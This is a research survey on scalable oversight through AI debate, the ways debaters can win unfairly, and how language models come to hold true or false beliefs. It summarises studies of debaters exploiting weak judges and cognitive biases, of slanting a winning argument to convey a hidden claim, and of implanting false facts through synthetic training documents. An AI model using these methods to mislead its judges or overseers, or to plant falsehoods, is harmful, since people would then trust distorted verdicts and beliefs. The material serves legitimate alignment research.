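For some problems, Brown-Cohen and colleagues can prove that the honest debater wins. They model a task as a computation, a long list of steps that follow written instructions. Some steps consult an oracle, a source whose answers the computation takes as given, which here represents human judgement. For example, the instructions for checking a contract of 10,000 clauses are to ask whether a competent lawyer would accept each clause, and to approve the contract if the answer is always yes. Paying a lawyer to read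 every clause for a single training reward would cost far too much.

In the simplest version, the first debater writes out the whole computation, including the answer it expects from the oracle at each step. The second debater names one step that it claims is wrong. The verifier checks only that step, consulting the oracle if the step depends on a judgement. If the step is wrong, the second debater wins, and otherwise the first does.

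The debate works because a computation that ends in the wrong answer must contain at least one wrong step, which an honest opponent can find by redoing the work. If every step is right, a dishonest opponent has no error to point to. The verifier needs the same number of oracle queries whether the contract has 10,000 clauses or a million. The honest debater does only a little more work than the computation itself requires, and it wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Lean's kernel has to check every inference in a proof, but this verifier needs to check only one step because an opponent has a reason to find the worst one.

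The theorem applies only if a person with enough patience could have checked the whole argument and the debaters can predict the oracle's answers very accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that some arguments may be too long for even a patient person to check. In those cases, a dishonest debater might quickly produce an argument whose flaw would take an honest debater exponentially long to find, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem.

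### When people give different answers

Because people disagree, Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the proof to an oracle that answers yes with some probability. Their example is a review of whether caffeine helps students learn. Under the instructions, the first debater must leave out studies with clear flaws. For one study, the first debater estimates that three quarters of people would see such a flaw. If the second debater disputes this estimate, the verifier puts the question to human raters. The first debater wins if the share of raters who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters.

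Small errors could still add up over a long computation, so the theorem needs a stability condition. Let *O* and *O*′ be two oracles, and let *δ* be the largest difference between their probabilities of answering yes to any one question. A computation *M* is *K*-Lipschitz at *O* if, for every other oracle *O*′,

$$\big|P(M^{O}=1)-P(M^{O'}=1)\big| < K\delta$$

where the left side is the change in the probability that the computation's final output is yes. A small *K* means that slightly different judges lead to only slightly different conclusions.

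The number of human judgements grows with *K*² but not with the length of the computation, and it can be enormous even when *K* = 1. In that case, the constants in the published protocol require the debater's estimate to match the raters' answers to within about a sixth of a percentage point, and require nearly 20 million judgements of the disputed step. A practical version would have to accept a much looser match. The theorem is therefore better evidence of how the number of judgements grows than of how many a debate would need.

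### Replacing the oracle

The definitions allow an oracle to be any source that answers yes or no, and the proof does not assume that its answers are true. When the theorem's conditions hold, debate finds whatever the computation would output with that oracle, even if the oracle is biased.

Suppose the instructions are to list the documents about Katyn, ask the oracle whether each is genuine, and name whoever the genuine ones implicate. The output is the NKVD if the oracle is a careful archivist, but the German army if the oracle is a Soviet censor who calls every paper that implicates the NKVD a forgery. In a debate with the censor as the oracle, the model arguing for the NKVD might dispute the step that marks the Politburo's decision as forged. The verifier would ask the censor, who would confirm the forgery, and the model blaming the Germans would win. That model is the honest debater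 by the theorem's definition, because it correctly reported what the computation outputs with this oracle.

The substitution is like changing the answer key for 7 × 8 from 56 to 54. The protocol, the proof and the number of questions stay the same, but the winner changes. The debaters must be able to predict the new oracle, but a censor with a fixed rule is easy to predict, probably easier than an archivist who weighs each document. The version for an oracle that always gives the same answer to the same question has no stability condition, so it does not rule out the substitution.

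Where the stability condition applies, it protects against mild bias. The theorem counts an answer as yes if the computation outputs yes more than two thirds of the time, and as no if it outputs yes less than one third of the time. If *K* = 2 and the biased judges differ from fair ones by at most 10 percentage points on every question, the output shifts by less than 20 points, which is not enough to turn a yes into a no. But a censor might lower the chance of accepting a document from 90% to 10%. This makes *δ* = 0.8 and the bound 1.6, which doesn't limit the shift because no probability can change by more than 1.

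Debate before a biased judge would still penalise a model for misquoting a document or miscounting the names on a list, because the verifier can check those steps without a judgement. Two governments that distrust each other could run the same instructions, each with its own judges, and trace any difference in their results to the first judgement on which they differ. Published rules can settle a disagreement between two Lean kernels, but a censor and an archivist who disagree about a signature would have to go back to the evidence.

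### Scattered and systematic errors

Brown-Cohen and colleagues list flawed human judgement as an open problem, and ask whether debate could still work if the oracle answered some questions wrongly. The July 2026 work by Chen and colleagues deals with one kind of error, and uses a single model instead of two debaters. No method of this sort can work for every computation that consults an oracle, so they add an assumption. In their main case, they assume the computation is robust, meaning that its output stays the same if a small fraction of the oracle's answers change.

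Random checks are useful when a computation is robust, meaning that changing a few answers would not change its output. Suppose a computation relies on the answers to 1,000 questions, and its output would stay the same if any ten of them changed. To change the output, a model would have to falsify at least eleven answers, and about 270 random checks would have a 95% chance of catching at least one of them. Chen and colleagues think robustness is a natural assumption because people make mistakes, and a conclusion that depended on every answer would not mean much.

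The definition allows the ten wrong answers to fall anywhere, so it covers even a censor who lies about ten documents. But a systematic bias affects every question of a certain kind. If 30 of the 1,000 documents implicate the NKVD, the censor rejects all 30, three times as many as the computation can tolerate. Random checks would not expose him, because the verifier checks the model's report of an answer by asking the oracle, who gives the same answer again. Some conclusions also depend on a single judgement, such as how much weight a moral rubric gives to autonomy, so they are not robust.

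Chen and colleagues suggest that trainers could make a task robust by rephrasing the question, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This works well when mistakes are independent. If each of five people has a 20% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong only about 6% of the time. But if they all learned from the same censored textbook and each has a 60% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong 68% of the time. Adding more people makes the result worse, and with 101 the majority is wrong about 98% of the time.

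### A correct verdict with a slanted argument

A sound judge may reach the correct verdict in a debate and still come away with a biased view of the subject. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can win by showing that it is unsafe, while choosing evidence that suggests neglected maintenance is the cause. The debate is not about the cause, so the verdict does not depend on whether that suggestion is fair.

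Holland and colleagues prove a version of this for the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed for varying human judgements. In each round, the debater adds a small amount Δ to its honest probability estimate if a hidden claim is true and subtracts Δ if it is false. If Δ is below a certain limit, the debater's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of what the underlying computation warrants. The transcript's information about the hidden claim grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T*, where *T* is the number of rounds, until it levels off. Many adjustments that are each too small to lose a debate can therefore together convey whether the claim is true.

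The effect is slow in this model. With *K* = 1 the limit on Δ is 1/2,400, so Δ²*T* reaches 1 only after 5.76 million rounds. Holland and colleagues also offer a partial remedy, which lets the opponent challenge a consistent drift over many rounds as well as a single bad estimate. A window of 256 rounds is enough to catch nudges at the limit, and a debater that persists with them wins at most one time in 150. Catching nudges half as large takes a window four times as long and more work from the verifier. The guarantee covers only nudging. A debater that stated only accurate facts about maintenance might leave no numerical drift to detect, just as a hundred accurate questions about employment could hide a fall in wages.

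### Judges with opposed beliefs

The theorems take the judge's answers as given, so experiments have to show whether debate helps real judges reach the truth. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this with 34 judges who held mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptics, selected from 650 candidates. The judges assessed 121 claims, including the claim that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. Experts had already labelled each claim true or false by comparing it with journal articles.

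In each debate, two copies of GPT-4o cited sources and argued for opposite verdicts over three rounds, and the judge could ask questions. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, one copy argued for a verdict that was right about half the time. Each condition had 448 sessions. The table shows the percentage of judgements that matched the experts' labels.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
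|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |

Both groups gained about seven points from debate. For the sceptics, the final advantage of debate over consultancy was only 4.7 points, which could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.2). Debate more clearly benefited the mainstream judges, who switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with a lone consultant and 8.6% of debates.

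Even without an opponent, consultants were more persuasive when they were right. Those arguing for the truth changed a mistaken judge's mind 74.7% of the time, while those arguing for a falsehood changed a correct judge's mind 50.7% of the time. Accuracy still fell slightly overall, because among the judges whose consultant disagreed with them, more had started out right than wrong. Being right therefore helped an advocate somewhat with or without an opponent, and having an opponent made it harder to persuade a judge of a falsehood.

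Judges with opposite beliefs ended up almost equally accurate, which is encouraging. But similar accuracy is weaker than the agreement two enemies reach when they multiply 7 by 8, since two groups can each be right 70% of the time and still disagree about many claims. Nearly a third of the verdicts were still wrong after the debate. The study could measure accuracy only because the experts had supplied an answer key. Someone who rejected that key would see the same results as evidence that debate moved people towards the experts' opinion.

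### People improved and model judges often did not

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study, with 507 people in five conditions. The questions covered ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft. About half the participants in each condition started with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each person chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

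Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = 0.028). In the consultancy condition, it went from 51.25% to 48.75%, a change well within chance. The debate group had started ten points lower, and below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of its gain may be a drift back towards 50%. Comparing the final scores, 57.6% and 48.75%, gives a more cautious estimate of the benefit. In a further condition, Carro and colleagues asked participants about a related topic after the debate. Participants scored 58.4%, which was not significantly different from chance.

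Combining several judges' verdicts improved accuracy. When the researchers grouped judges and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further.

Most training needs far more verdicts than people can supply, so trainers would like to use models as judges. Debate had mixed effects on these judges' accuracy. It raised GPT-5.2's from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Gemma-3-4B's, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information, and the stronger models probably knew most of the answers already.

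They also told some model judges to hold a false belief but allowed them to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Under this instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 answered 13.1% of the questions correctly before the debate and 8.1% after it, so hearing the truth well argued did not correct the belief. In panels of seven copies of the same model, judges in the minority gave up correct answers in 16.5% of cases and wrong answers in only 8.6%. In panels of different models, they gave up correct answers less often than wrong ones, at 11.1% and 27.8%. This supports the point about textbooks, because a majority is useful only if its members don't all make the same mistakes.

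The researchers did not train the debaters in any of these experiments, so the results show how judges react to arguments but not what the models would learn from being rewarded for winning. Carro and colleagues cite two recent attempts at such training. Wells and colleagues trained debaters using a weaker model as the judge, which raised accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues found that training with debate reduced this kind of exploitation compared with ordinary feedback from a model.

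### Rhetoric that helps either side

A debater can also win by exploiting the way people think. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, October 2026) reports a preregistered study of this, meaning that the researchers recorded their hypotheses and methods in advance. They used four detective stories with known solutions. One model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The judges saw only the debate, not the story.

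The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit one of four biases. The rewritten arguments used an early piece of information to anchor the reader's view (anchoring), were longer (verbosity), used professional-sounding jargon, or contained logical fallacies. In half of the altered debates, the researchers rewrote the arguments of the side accusing the culprit, and in the other half, those of the side accusing the innocent suspect. Including four unaltered debates for comparison, there were 68 debates, and each of 369 people judged one.

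The rewriting shifted verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points on average (*p* = 0.002, 95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own because each technique had too few judges. In Scott Alexander's terms, this rhetoric is a symmetric weapon, because a debater can use it just as well against an innocent suspect as against the culprit.

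Two features of the design limit the result. The researchers kept an altered debate only if it moved the verdict of at least one of six model judges in the intended direction and moved none the other way, so ordinary padding or jargon may have a smaller effect. They also altered only one side of each debate, but training could teach both debaters the same tricks. The tricks might then cancel out, although the judge would have to find the facts among more padding.

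Accuracy was 63% when the model accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of speaking order, but the order was fixed within each story. The culprit's accuser spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, and the stories where it spoke first may have been easier. If the groups were about equal in size, overall accuracy was around 52%, barely better than guessing. The cases were hard because the researchers had chosen the innocent suspect whom readers of each story most often thought guilty, but a reward based on such verdicts would teach a model almost nothing about who committed the crime.

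Judges who explained their verdict by pointing to physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Liu and colleagues did not tell judges what to look for, so better judges may just be more likely to mention such evidence. If directing judges to physical evidence does make them more accurate, debate would work best where the arguments lead back to something a judge can check.

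### Debates without an answer key

Every question in these experiments had a correct answer. An earlier study, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), used questions that have none, such as moral dilemmas and whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. The researchers asked four models for their views on 300 scenarios, five times each, and then reworded the scenarios. They kept the 145 scenarios on which every model's view stayed the same after the rewording, and treated those views as the models' beliefs.

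Before a debate, the researchers described a judge who was likely to disagree with a model's belief and asked the model which side it wanted to defend. In one case, the model had put duty ahead of revenge, and the researchers described a vindictive judge who favoured vigilante justice. The models tended to choose the side the judge was said to favour, but they rarely abandoned their own view when given no description of the judge. Training that rewards winning gives a model an incentive to behave this way. If both debaters prefer the judge's side, the opposing case may be argued weakly or not at all.

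The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had instructions to be objective. It favoured models more often when they defended what they believed, and in these debates all four models earned higher Elo ratings, which are based on wins and losses. GPT-5 then compared individual arguments without being told which ones matched the beliefs of the model that wrote them, and it rated the arguments against those beliefs as clearer and more relevant. So the side that persuaded the judge did not necessarily have the better arguments.

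Nobody can calculate the judge's accuracy in these debates, because without an answer key there is no way to count the correct verdicts. Win rates and Elo ratings can still be calculated, since they require only a winner. If the judge always chose the more permissive answer to a dilemma, the debaters who defended it would get excellent ratings whether or not that answer was right.

Carro and colleagues think their results support the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. The results do support it if lying means arguing against one's own belief. But trainers need the premise to hold for false answers, including those a debater sincerely believes. The judge's own opinions could also account for much of the effect. In simultaneous debates, the judge chose the same answer to a scenario 84.5% of the time, whichever models were arguing. If the debaters had picked up similar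 opinions from similar training text, they would usually have believed the side the judge already preferred.

A model's beliefs come from its training, and later training can implant new ones. Suppose a government trained two debaters and a judge on censored histories, so that all three believed the Germans had committed the Katyn massacre. The debater assigned to blame the NKVD would be arguing against its own belief and, if the pattern Carro and colleagues found held, would be less persuasive. Debate would then favour the false answer, even though the debater defending that answer sincerely believed it.

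## Whether language models favour true answers without a checker

A language model learns most of its facts during pretraining, before any verifier scores it. In this stage, a program feeds the model a huge amount of text and adjusts its parameters to make each next word more probable. If a page gives 54 as the answer to 7 × 8, the adjustment makes 54 more probable, just as it would for the correct answer, 56. Training on many pages could still favour true answers if true statements are more consistent with one another than false ones and therefore easier to predict.

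### Why true answers might be easier to predict

This idea comes from data compression. A computer can use a model's predictions to compress text, storing each word in about −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the model gave that word. Better predictions therefore produce smaller files.

Suppose a training text contains 1,000 multiplication problems, each appearing once with the correct answer and once with a wrong one. One rule, how to multiply, generates all the correct answers. If each wrong answer is independent and equally likely to be any of 16 numbers, no rule generates them, and storing them takes another 4 bits per problem, or 4,000 bits in all. A model with limited capacity might learn to multiply but never learn most of the wrong answers. According to the compression hypothesis, models trained on messy text tend to favour correct answers because errors are more varied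 and therefore harder to compress.

But some sets of false answers follow a single rule. If every wrong answer comes from "multiply, then add one", a model can store the wrong answers as compactly as the correct ones, so the hypothesis predicts no preference for either.

When errors are scattered, comparing the correct answer with a single wrong one also overstates how strongly a model favours the truth. Suppose half the copies of a problem give the correct answer, 56, and the other half are split evenly among ten wrong answers. A model that reproduced these frequencies would give 56 a probability of 50% and each wrong answer 5%. It would rate 56 ten times as likely as any single wrong answer, even though its total probability of being wrong was also 50%.

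### Training on right and wrong answers

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, built an experiment that avoids this trap. He trained small models from scratch on 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. He then added up the probabilities of every wrong solution that his error generator could have produced, and calculated the correct solution's share:

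$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

A model that only reproduces the training frequencies has a share of exactly 50%, however many forms the errors take. A share above 50% therefore indicates a preference for the correct solution.

In the first condition, the errors were random. A wrong solution might simplify 6*x* + 15 − 4*x* to 2*x* + 11 instead of 2*x* + 15. A model with 86 million parameters assigned 59.0% of the probability to the correct solutions, and the figure was 59.4% for a second set of problems from a different generator. Comparing each correct solution only with the one error in the training text would have given 77.6%, making the preference look three times as large (27.6 points above 50% instead of 9).

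Smaller models had shares below 50% on the first set of problems, down to 18.6% at 3.5 million parameters. Small models spread probability over solutions that never appeared in training, which lowers the share whichever solutions they favour, so these results probably don't mean that they favoured errors. In a related test, a model of 3.5 million parameters trained only on correct solutions gave them just 64.1%. On the second set of problems, models favoured correct solutions from 12 million parameters up.

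In the second condition, the errors followed one false rule for each type of problem, such as expanding *a*(*b* + *c*) as *ab* + *c*, and the preference for correct solutions disappeared. Their share was between 43.5% and 48.8%. Part of the shortfall from 50% came from length, because the false solutions were slightly shorter and shorter texts are more probable. Among problems whose solutions were equally long, the share was between 46.7% and 49.3%.

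Models did favour correct solutions over those produced by one consistent false rule, which added a fixed number to the first multiplication in each solution and left the later steps correct. They favoured the correct solutions 55.6% of the time at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. Perhaps the false first step conflicted with the correct steps after it, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation.

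A third condition used errors that looked varied but followed a pattern. Each wrong answer was the real product plus one of ten offsets, and the last digit of one number in the problem determined the offset. If the offset for numbers ending in 7 were 3, 47 × 8 would become 379 instead of 376. The table shows the correct solutions' share in larger models, using solutions of equal length.

| Errors in the training text | 418 million | 474 million | 1.12 billion | 2.16 billion | 3.08 billion |
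|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.8% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
| One consistent rule | 50.2% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Learnable pattern | 44.7% | 43.4% | 43.8% | 43.1% | 43.7% |

In the last row, at 474 million parameters, the model still gave the correct solution more probability than the wrong answer that the pattern picked, at 65.1% of their combined probability. The share in that row fell below 50% because the model also gave some probability to other wrong answers. Krestnikov cannot tell whether the models had moved towards the false pattern or had just become less confident in their arithmetic.

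The frequency of consistent errors mattered a great deal, and such an error seems to need only a majority of the text for a model to prefer it. When solutions that followed the false rule made up 60% of the text, the smallest model preferred them in 72% of comparisons, and at 80% it preferred them in 90%. Random errors had much less effect, even when they outnumbered correct solutions. An 86-million-parameter model trained on four different random errors for every correct solution still gave the correct ones 36.1% of the probability, when frequency alone would have given them 20%.

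These results support a weaker hypothesis than the one Krestnikov began with. In an earlier version of the paper, he claimed that models resist a false system more strongly when its description is longer, that they score below chance against coherent errors, and that the preference for truth appears at every model size. He withdrew all three claims after running better controls. To test the first, he varied the number of constants a false rule had to store from 1 to 64. At 86 million parameters, the score on the usual comparison with one wrong answer rose from 55.6% to 71.8%, but the share fell slightly, from 55.6% to 51.3%. The models had failed to learn the longer tables and had spread their guesses. He now treats compression as a motivation for the experiments and concludes that the preference for truth depends on whether a model can predict the errors.

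The paper is a single-author preprint. Its largest models are far smaller than commercial ones, most of the larger-scale results rest on two training runs each, and nearly all the evidence comes from mathematics. An older model design with 413 million parameters barely showed the preference even against random errors (51.2%), so the effect may depend on architecture. When Krestnikov replaced names consistently in Wikipedia paragraphs, such as changing every "France" to "Japan", the models again showed no preference for the original. This extends the result for consistent errors to ordinary prose, though the test controlled less well for length.

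Scattered errors help users even when the model shows no preference for true answers by the share measure. A chatbot that gives its most probable answer will say 56 if 56 has half the probability and several wrong answers split the other half. When Krestnikov had the 86-million-parameter models write their own solutions, those trained with random errors solved 52.8% of the test problems, compared with 35.5% for those trained with a consistent false rule.

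### Implanting false facts in a trained model

Commercial models already know a great deal, which might protect them from learning a particular falsehood. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested this by implanting 24 false facts, one at a time, in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. For each fact, the researchers wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true. Another language model then produced 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers trained Llama on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Generating the documents for one fact cost $16 to $80, depending on the model that wrote them.

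The facts were of four kinds. Some concerned events after Llama's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025. Others were false but plausible accounts of earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV tour in 2022. A third group contained subtle technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The fourth contradicted basic knowledge, for example by stating that gravity weakens with the cube of the distance instead of the square.

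A model can repeat a sentence without using it for anything else, so Slocum and colleagues used three tests to measure what they call belief depth, the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in pretraining. One example of an implanted fact is the false claim that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F (the usual figure is 350 °F).

The first test, generality, is whether the model uses the fact in other tasks. The researchers asked for code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and a rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. The second, robustness, is whether the model keeps to the fact when challenged. They told the model that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles, asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the fact, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue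 against the fact over four turns. For the third test, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity, to separate ordinary true statements from false ones, and then checked how it classified the implanted fact.

Most of the implanted facts passed the tests. The models applied them to tasks several steps removed, and usually kept to them when Claude pointed out contradictions. They often tried to convince Claude that it was wrong, citing details from the invented documents. In a further test with Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons at length before answering, extra reasoning made almost no difference. Once the model had adopted the true or the false version in its reasoning, it switched to the other at most 10% of the time. In one transcript about cakes, it acknowledged that 350 °F was common advice but settled on 450 °F.

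Models did not consistently treat falsehoods that contradicted basic knowledge as true. The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The ordinary probes classified most implanted falsehoods as true, but not the most blatant ones. A stricter probe, trained to detect implanted falsehoods in a smaller Llama model, caught most of them. It missed all those about events after the training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. Slocum and colleagues point out that a probe may be detecting traces of the artificial documents, so the model may not reject every falsehood that the probe catches.

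The case for debate depends on an honest opponent being able to expose a lie, but in these tests an opponent arguing for the truth often failed to persuade a model that had learned the falsehood. The experiment measured only whether the model changed its position, so the opponent might still have persuaded human judges.

The researchers also varied the documents to find out what made implanting a false fact more effective. Making the documents more consistent with the invented world and more direct about the fact helped substantially. Attributing the claims to famous people and institutions, to fictional ones or to nobody in particular made no clear difference. A warning at the top of every document that its contents were false reduced the effect only for facts that contradicted basic knowledge. Implanting worked at least as well in larger models as in smaller ones.

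The best predictor of success was the probability the model assigned to the false answer before training, which accounted for around 60% of the variation between facts on most measures. This may explain why the law of gravity was harder to change than a fact about Dustin Johnson. Pretraining text connects gravity to orbits, tides and many homework problems, whereas few documents depend on a golfer's choice of tour. Training has more difficulty changing whatever the model already expects, which in physics is usually true. A model that had learned a false account from most of its pretraining text would presumably be similarly hard to correct.

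Slocum and colleagues show that a modest amount of training is enough to make many falsehoods behave like knowledge in a language model. They did not set out to measure whether true facts are easier to implant than false ones. That would require comparing true and false facts that the model found equally improbable, each implanted with the same number of documents.

*Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) suggests that a model can learn to accept false facts in general, including ones it wasn't trained on. Sutradhar and Roger trained Qwen3-8B on documents about false facts, with each fact stated in a special tag before its document. They then put a new false fact in the tag and asked simple questions about it. Before this training, the model acted on the fact without citing the tag as its source 9% of the time. The figure rose to 65% after training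 on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and the effect was smaller on two public collections. The model also abandoned these beliefs under pressure more often than beliefs it acquired through separate training on each fact.

Sutradhar and Roger looked for hidden doubt by decoding the model's internal activity into words and counting terms such as "false" and "mistaken". The original model produced many of these terms when the tag contained a false fact, while the trained model produced few, about as many as when the fact was true. They also used GRPO to reward the model for acting on the false fact without mentioning the tag, which raised its scores further. They warn that these higher scores are harder to trust because the reward was almost the same as the measure of belief.

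### Training on consistency without labels

If pretraining leaves a model with a good sense of what is true, trainers might be able to bring it out without an answer key. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, do this by searching for a set of labels that fit together. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), gives a set of labelled examples *D* the score

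$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled examples}) - I(D)$$

where *x*ᵢ is a claim and *y*ᵢ its label, true or false. The sum is high if the model can predict each label from all the others. *I*(*D*) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same question both labelled true, and *α* sets the balance between the two parts.

The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It then repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label the model rates most probable given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally if it falls, so that it can recover from early mistakes. Finally, the trainers tune the model on these labels.

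Four claims show what the score can and cannot do: 7 × 8 = 56, 7 × 8 = 54, 6 × 9 = 54 and 6 × 9 = 56. Labelling them true, false, true, false follows the rules of arithmetic, while labelling them true, false, false, true follows the rule that the answer is always 56. Neither set contains a contradiction, since each question has only one answer labelled true. Which set scores higher therefore depends on which rule the pretrained model can more easily recognise in the labels. For arithmetic, that will very probably be the correct rule.

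ICM works well on standard tests. Wen and colleagues found that it matched training on correct labels for school mathematics problems and for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. It also guessed which of two blog posts a man had written with 80% accuracy, compared with 60% for people. In a larger trial, they used ICM to train a reward model without human labels, then used that model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding.

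The researchers also built a task that ICM should fail. They defined any poem that mentioned the sun as better than any poem that did not, and asked the model only which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing. It can recover a concept that the model already associates with the question, but not a private, invented rule. A censor could not rely on ICM to teach a model an eccentric doctrine unless the pretraining text had already made that doctrine familiar.

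Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, explain why such methods work at all. They define the coherence *χ* of a set of answers by adding up the log-probability of each answer given the ones before it:

$$\chi = \log_2 P(a_1) + \log_2 P(a_2 \mid a_1) + \log_2 P(a_3 \mid a_1, a_2) + \dots$$

The total is the log-probability of the whole set, so the most coherent answers are those the model can store in the fewest bits. In one example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. Mustard is more popular on burgers and ketchup on fries, at 35% each, but only 17.5% of people choose that combination. Mayonnaise on both is therefore the most coherent pair of answers, even though it is not the favourite for either food.

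By this account, the missing supervision comes from pretraining. Qiu and colleagues prove a guarantee for training that combines coherence with *N* labelled examples. With probability 1 − *δ*, accuracy is at least

$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{2G + 2\log_2(1/\delta)}{N}}, \qquad G = -2\chi(\text{correct answers}) + \log_2 e$$

Suppose there are 10,000 labelled examples and *δ* is 5%. If the pretrained model can store the complete set of correct answers in 100 bits, the guarantee is about 80% accuracy. If it needs 1,000 bits because it gives the correct answers a low probability, the guarantee drops to about 37%. These figures are lower limits, so actual accuracy could be much higher, but they show that the method depends on how probable pretraining made the correct answers. The theory also covers a form of debate in which two copies of a model revise their arguments in response to each other, without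 a judge.

The main objection to label-free training is that truth may not be the most prominent pattern in the data. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several such methods on statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each statement had one label for accuracy and an unrelated one for political leaning. When the researchers asked which statements were factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that agreed better with political leaning than with accuracy. This happened even with a probe trained on true and false comparisons of numbers.

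They found a milder version of the problem in mathematics. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost over ten percentage points of accuracy. Adding extra punctuation to a solution or changing its tense reduced accuracy much less, probably because these features are less prominent to the model. In another test, they mixed mathematics problems with political opinions that have no agreed answer. The methods labelled the opinions about as confidently as the mathematics.

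Canavan and colleagues used fairly small Llama models and did not test ICM itself, though they included a method that needs less computation and that earlier work had found similarly accurate. They also concede that mixing school mathematics with political opinions is unrealistic. Still, the PolitiFact result is a serious warning, because trainers would most want a label-free method for disputed questions, where they would have no correct labels with which to detect that it had sorted statements by party. Some of the probes in the experiment found a scale without determining which end meant "true", and the researchers chose the end that agreed better with the correct labels, which they could not have done without those labels.

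### What this implies for a national history

Neither Krestnikov nor Slocum and colleagues tested a national history or an ideology. Slocum and colleagues say that they studied isolated facts, and that interconnected belief systems and beliefs about values remain to be tested. Applying these results to official doctrine is therefore an inference.

Suppose a government caused a famine by seizing grain, and its schoolbooks, newspapers and encyclopaedias all blame a drought. Because these sources repeat the same false account, the true one would lack the advantage that correct arithmetic had when errors were scattered. If the government lies about many events, its lies may also follow a learnable pattern, with the official account blaming outsiders or the weather whenever the facts are embarrassing. A model could predict such lies much as Krestnikov's models learned to predict an offset from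 a digit. Frequency would also matter, since the official version could easily be the majority version in a language in which the state publishes most of the text.

However, a false account of a famine can conflict with more kinds of evidence than a false arithmetic rule can. Rainfall records might show a wet year, trade figures might show grain exports, and foreign diplomats might have described the seizures in letters. In a suggestive experiment, Krestnikov added steps to the problems that checked the false rules against other kinds of calculation. The smallest model then preferred the correct solution in 70.9% of comparisons, up from 47.2%. At 86 million parameters, the figure rose from 51.4% to 60.5%. He did not calculate the share for these problems, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If the effect carries over to history, a model should favour a false account less as its training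 text includes more records that contradict it, provided that the model connects those records with the account.

The government could respond by falsifying the rainfall records as well. Slocum and colleagues' finding that consistent documents work best suggests this would help, but each new falsehood would also need to fit the harvests in neighbouring countries and whatever else the model knows. The implanted law of gravity became brittle in this situation. Far fewer records bear on an invented motive or an invented private conversation between two ministers, so either should be easier to sustain. For example, the Soviet account of Katyn conflicted with aerial photographs, but a false story about why Stalin ordered the shootings would not have conflicted with them.

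Claims about values have even less to contradict them. "The nation comes before the individual" and its opposite are both simple principles, and a writer can apply either one consistently to every event in a country's history. The compression hypothesis gives no reason to expect a model to favour the correct one, if there is one. A label-free method would tend to pick whichever principle was more familiar from the pretraining text.

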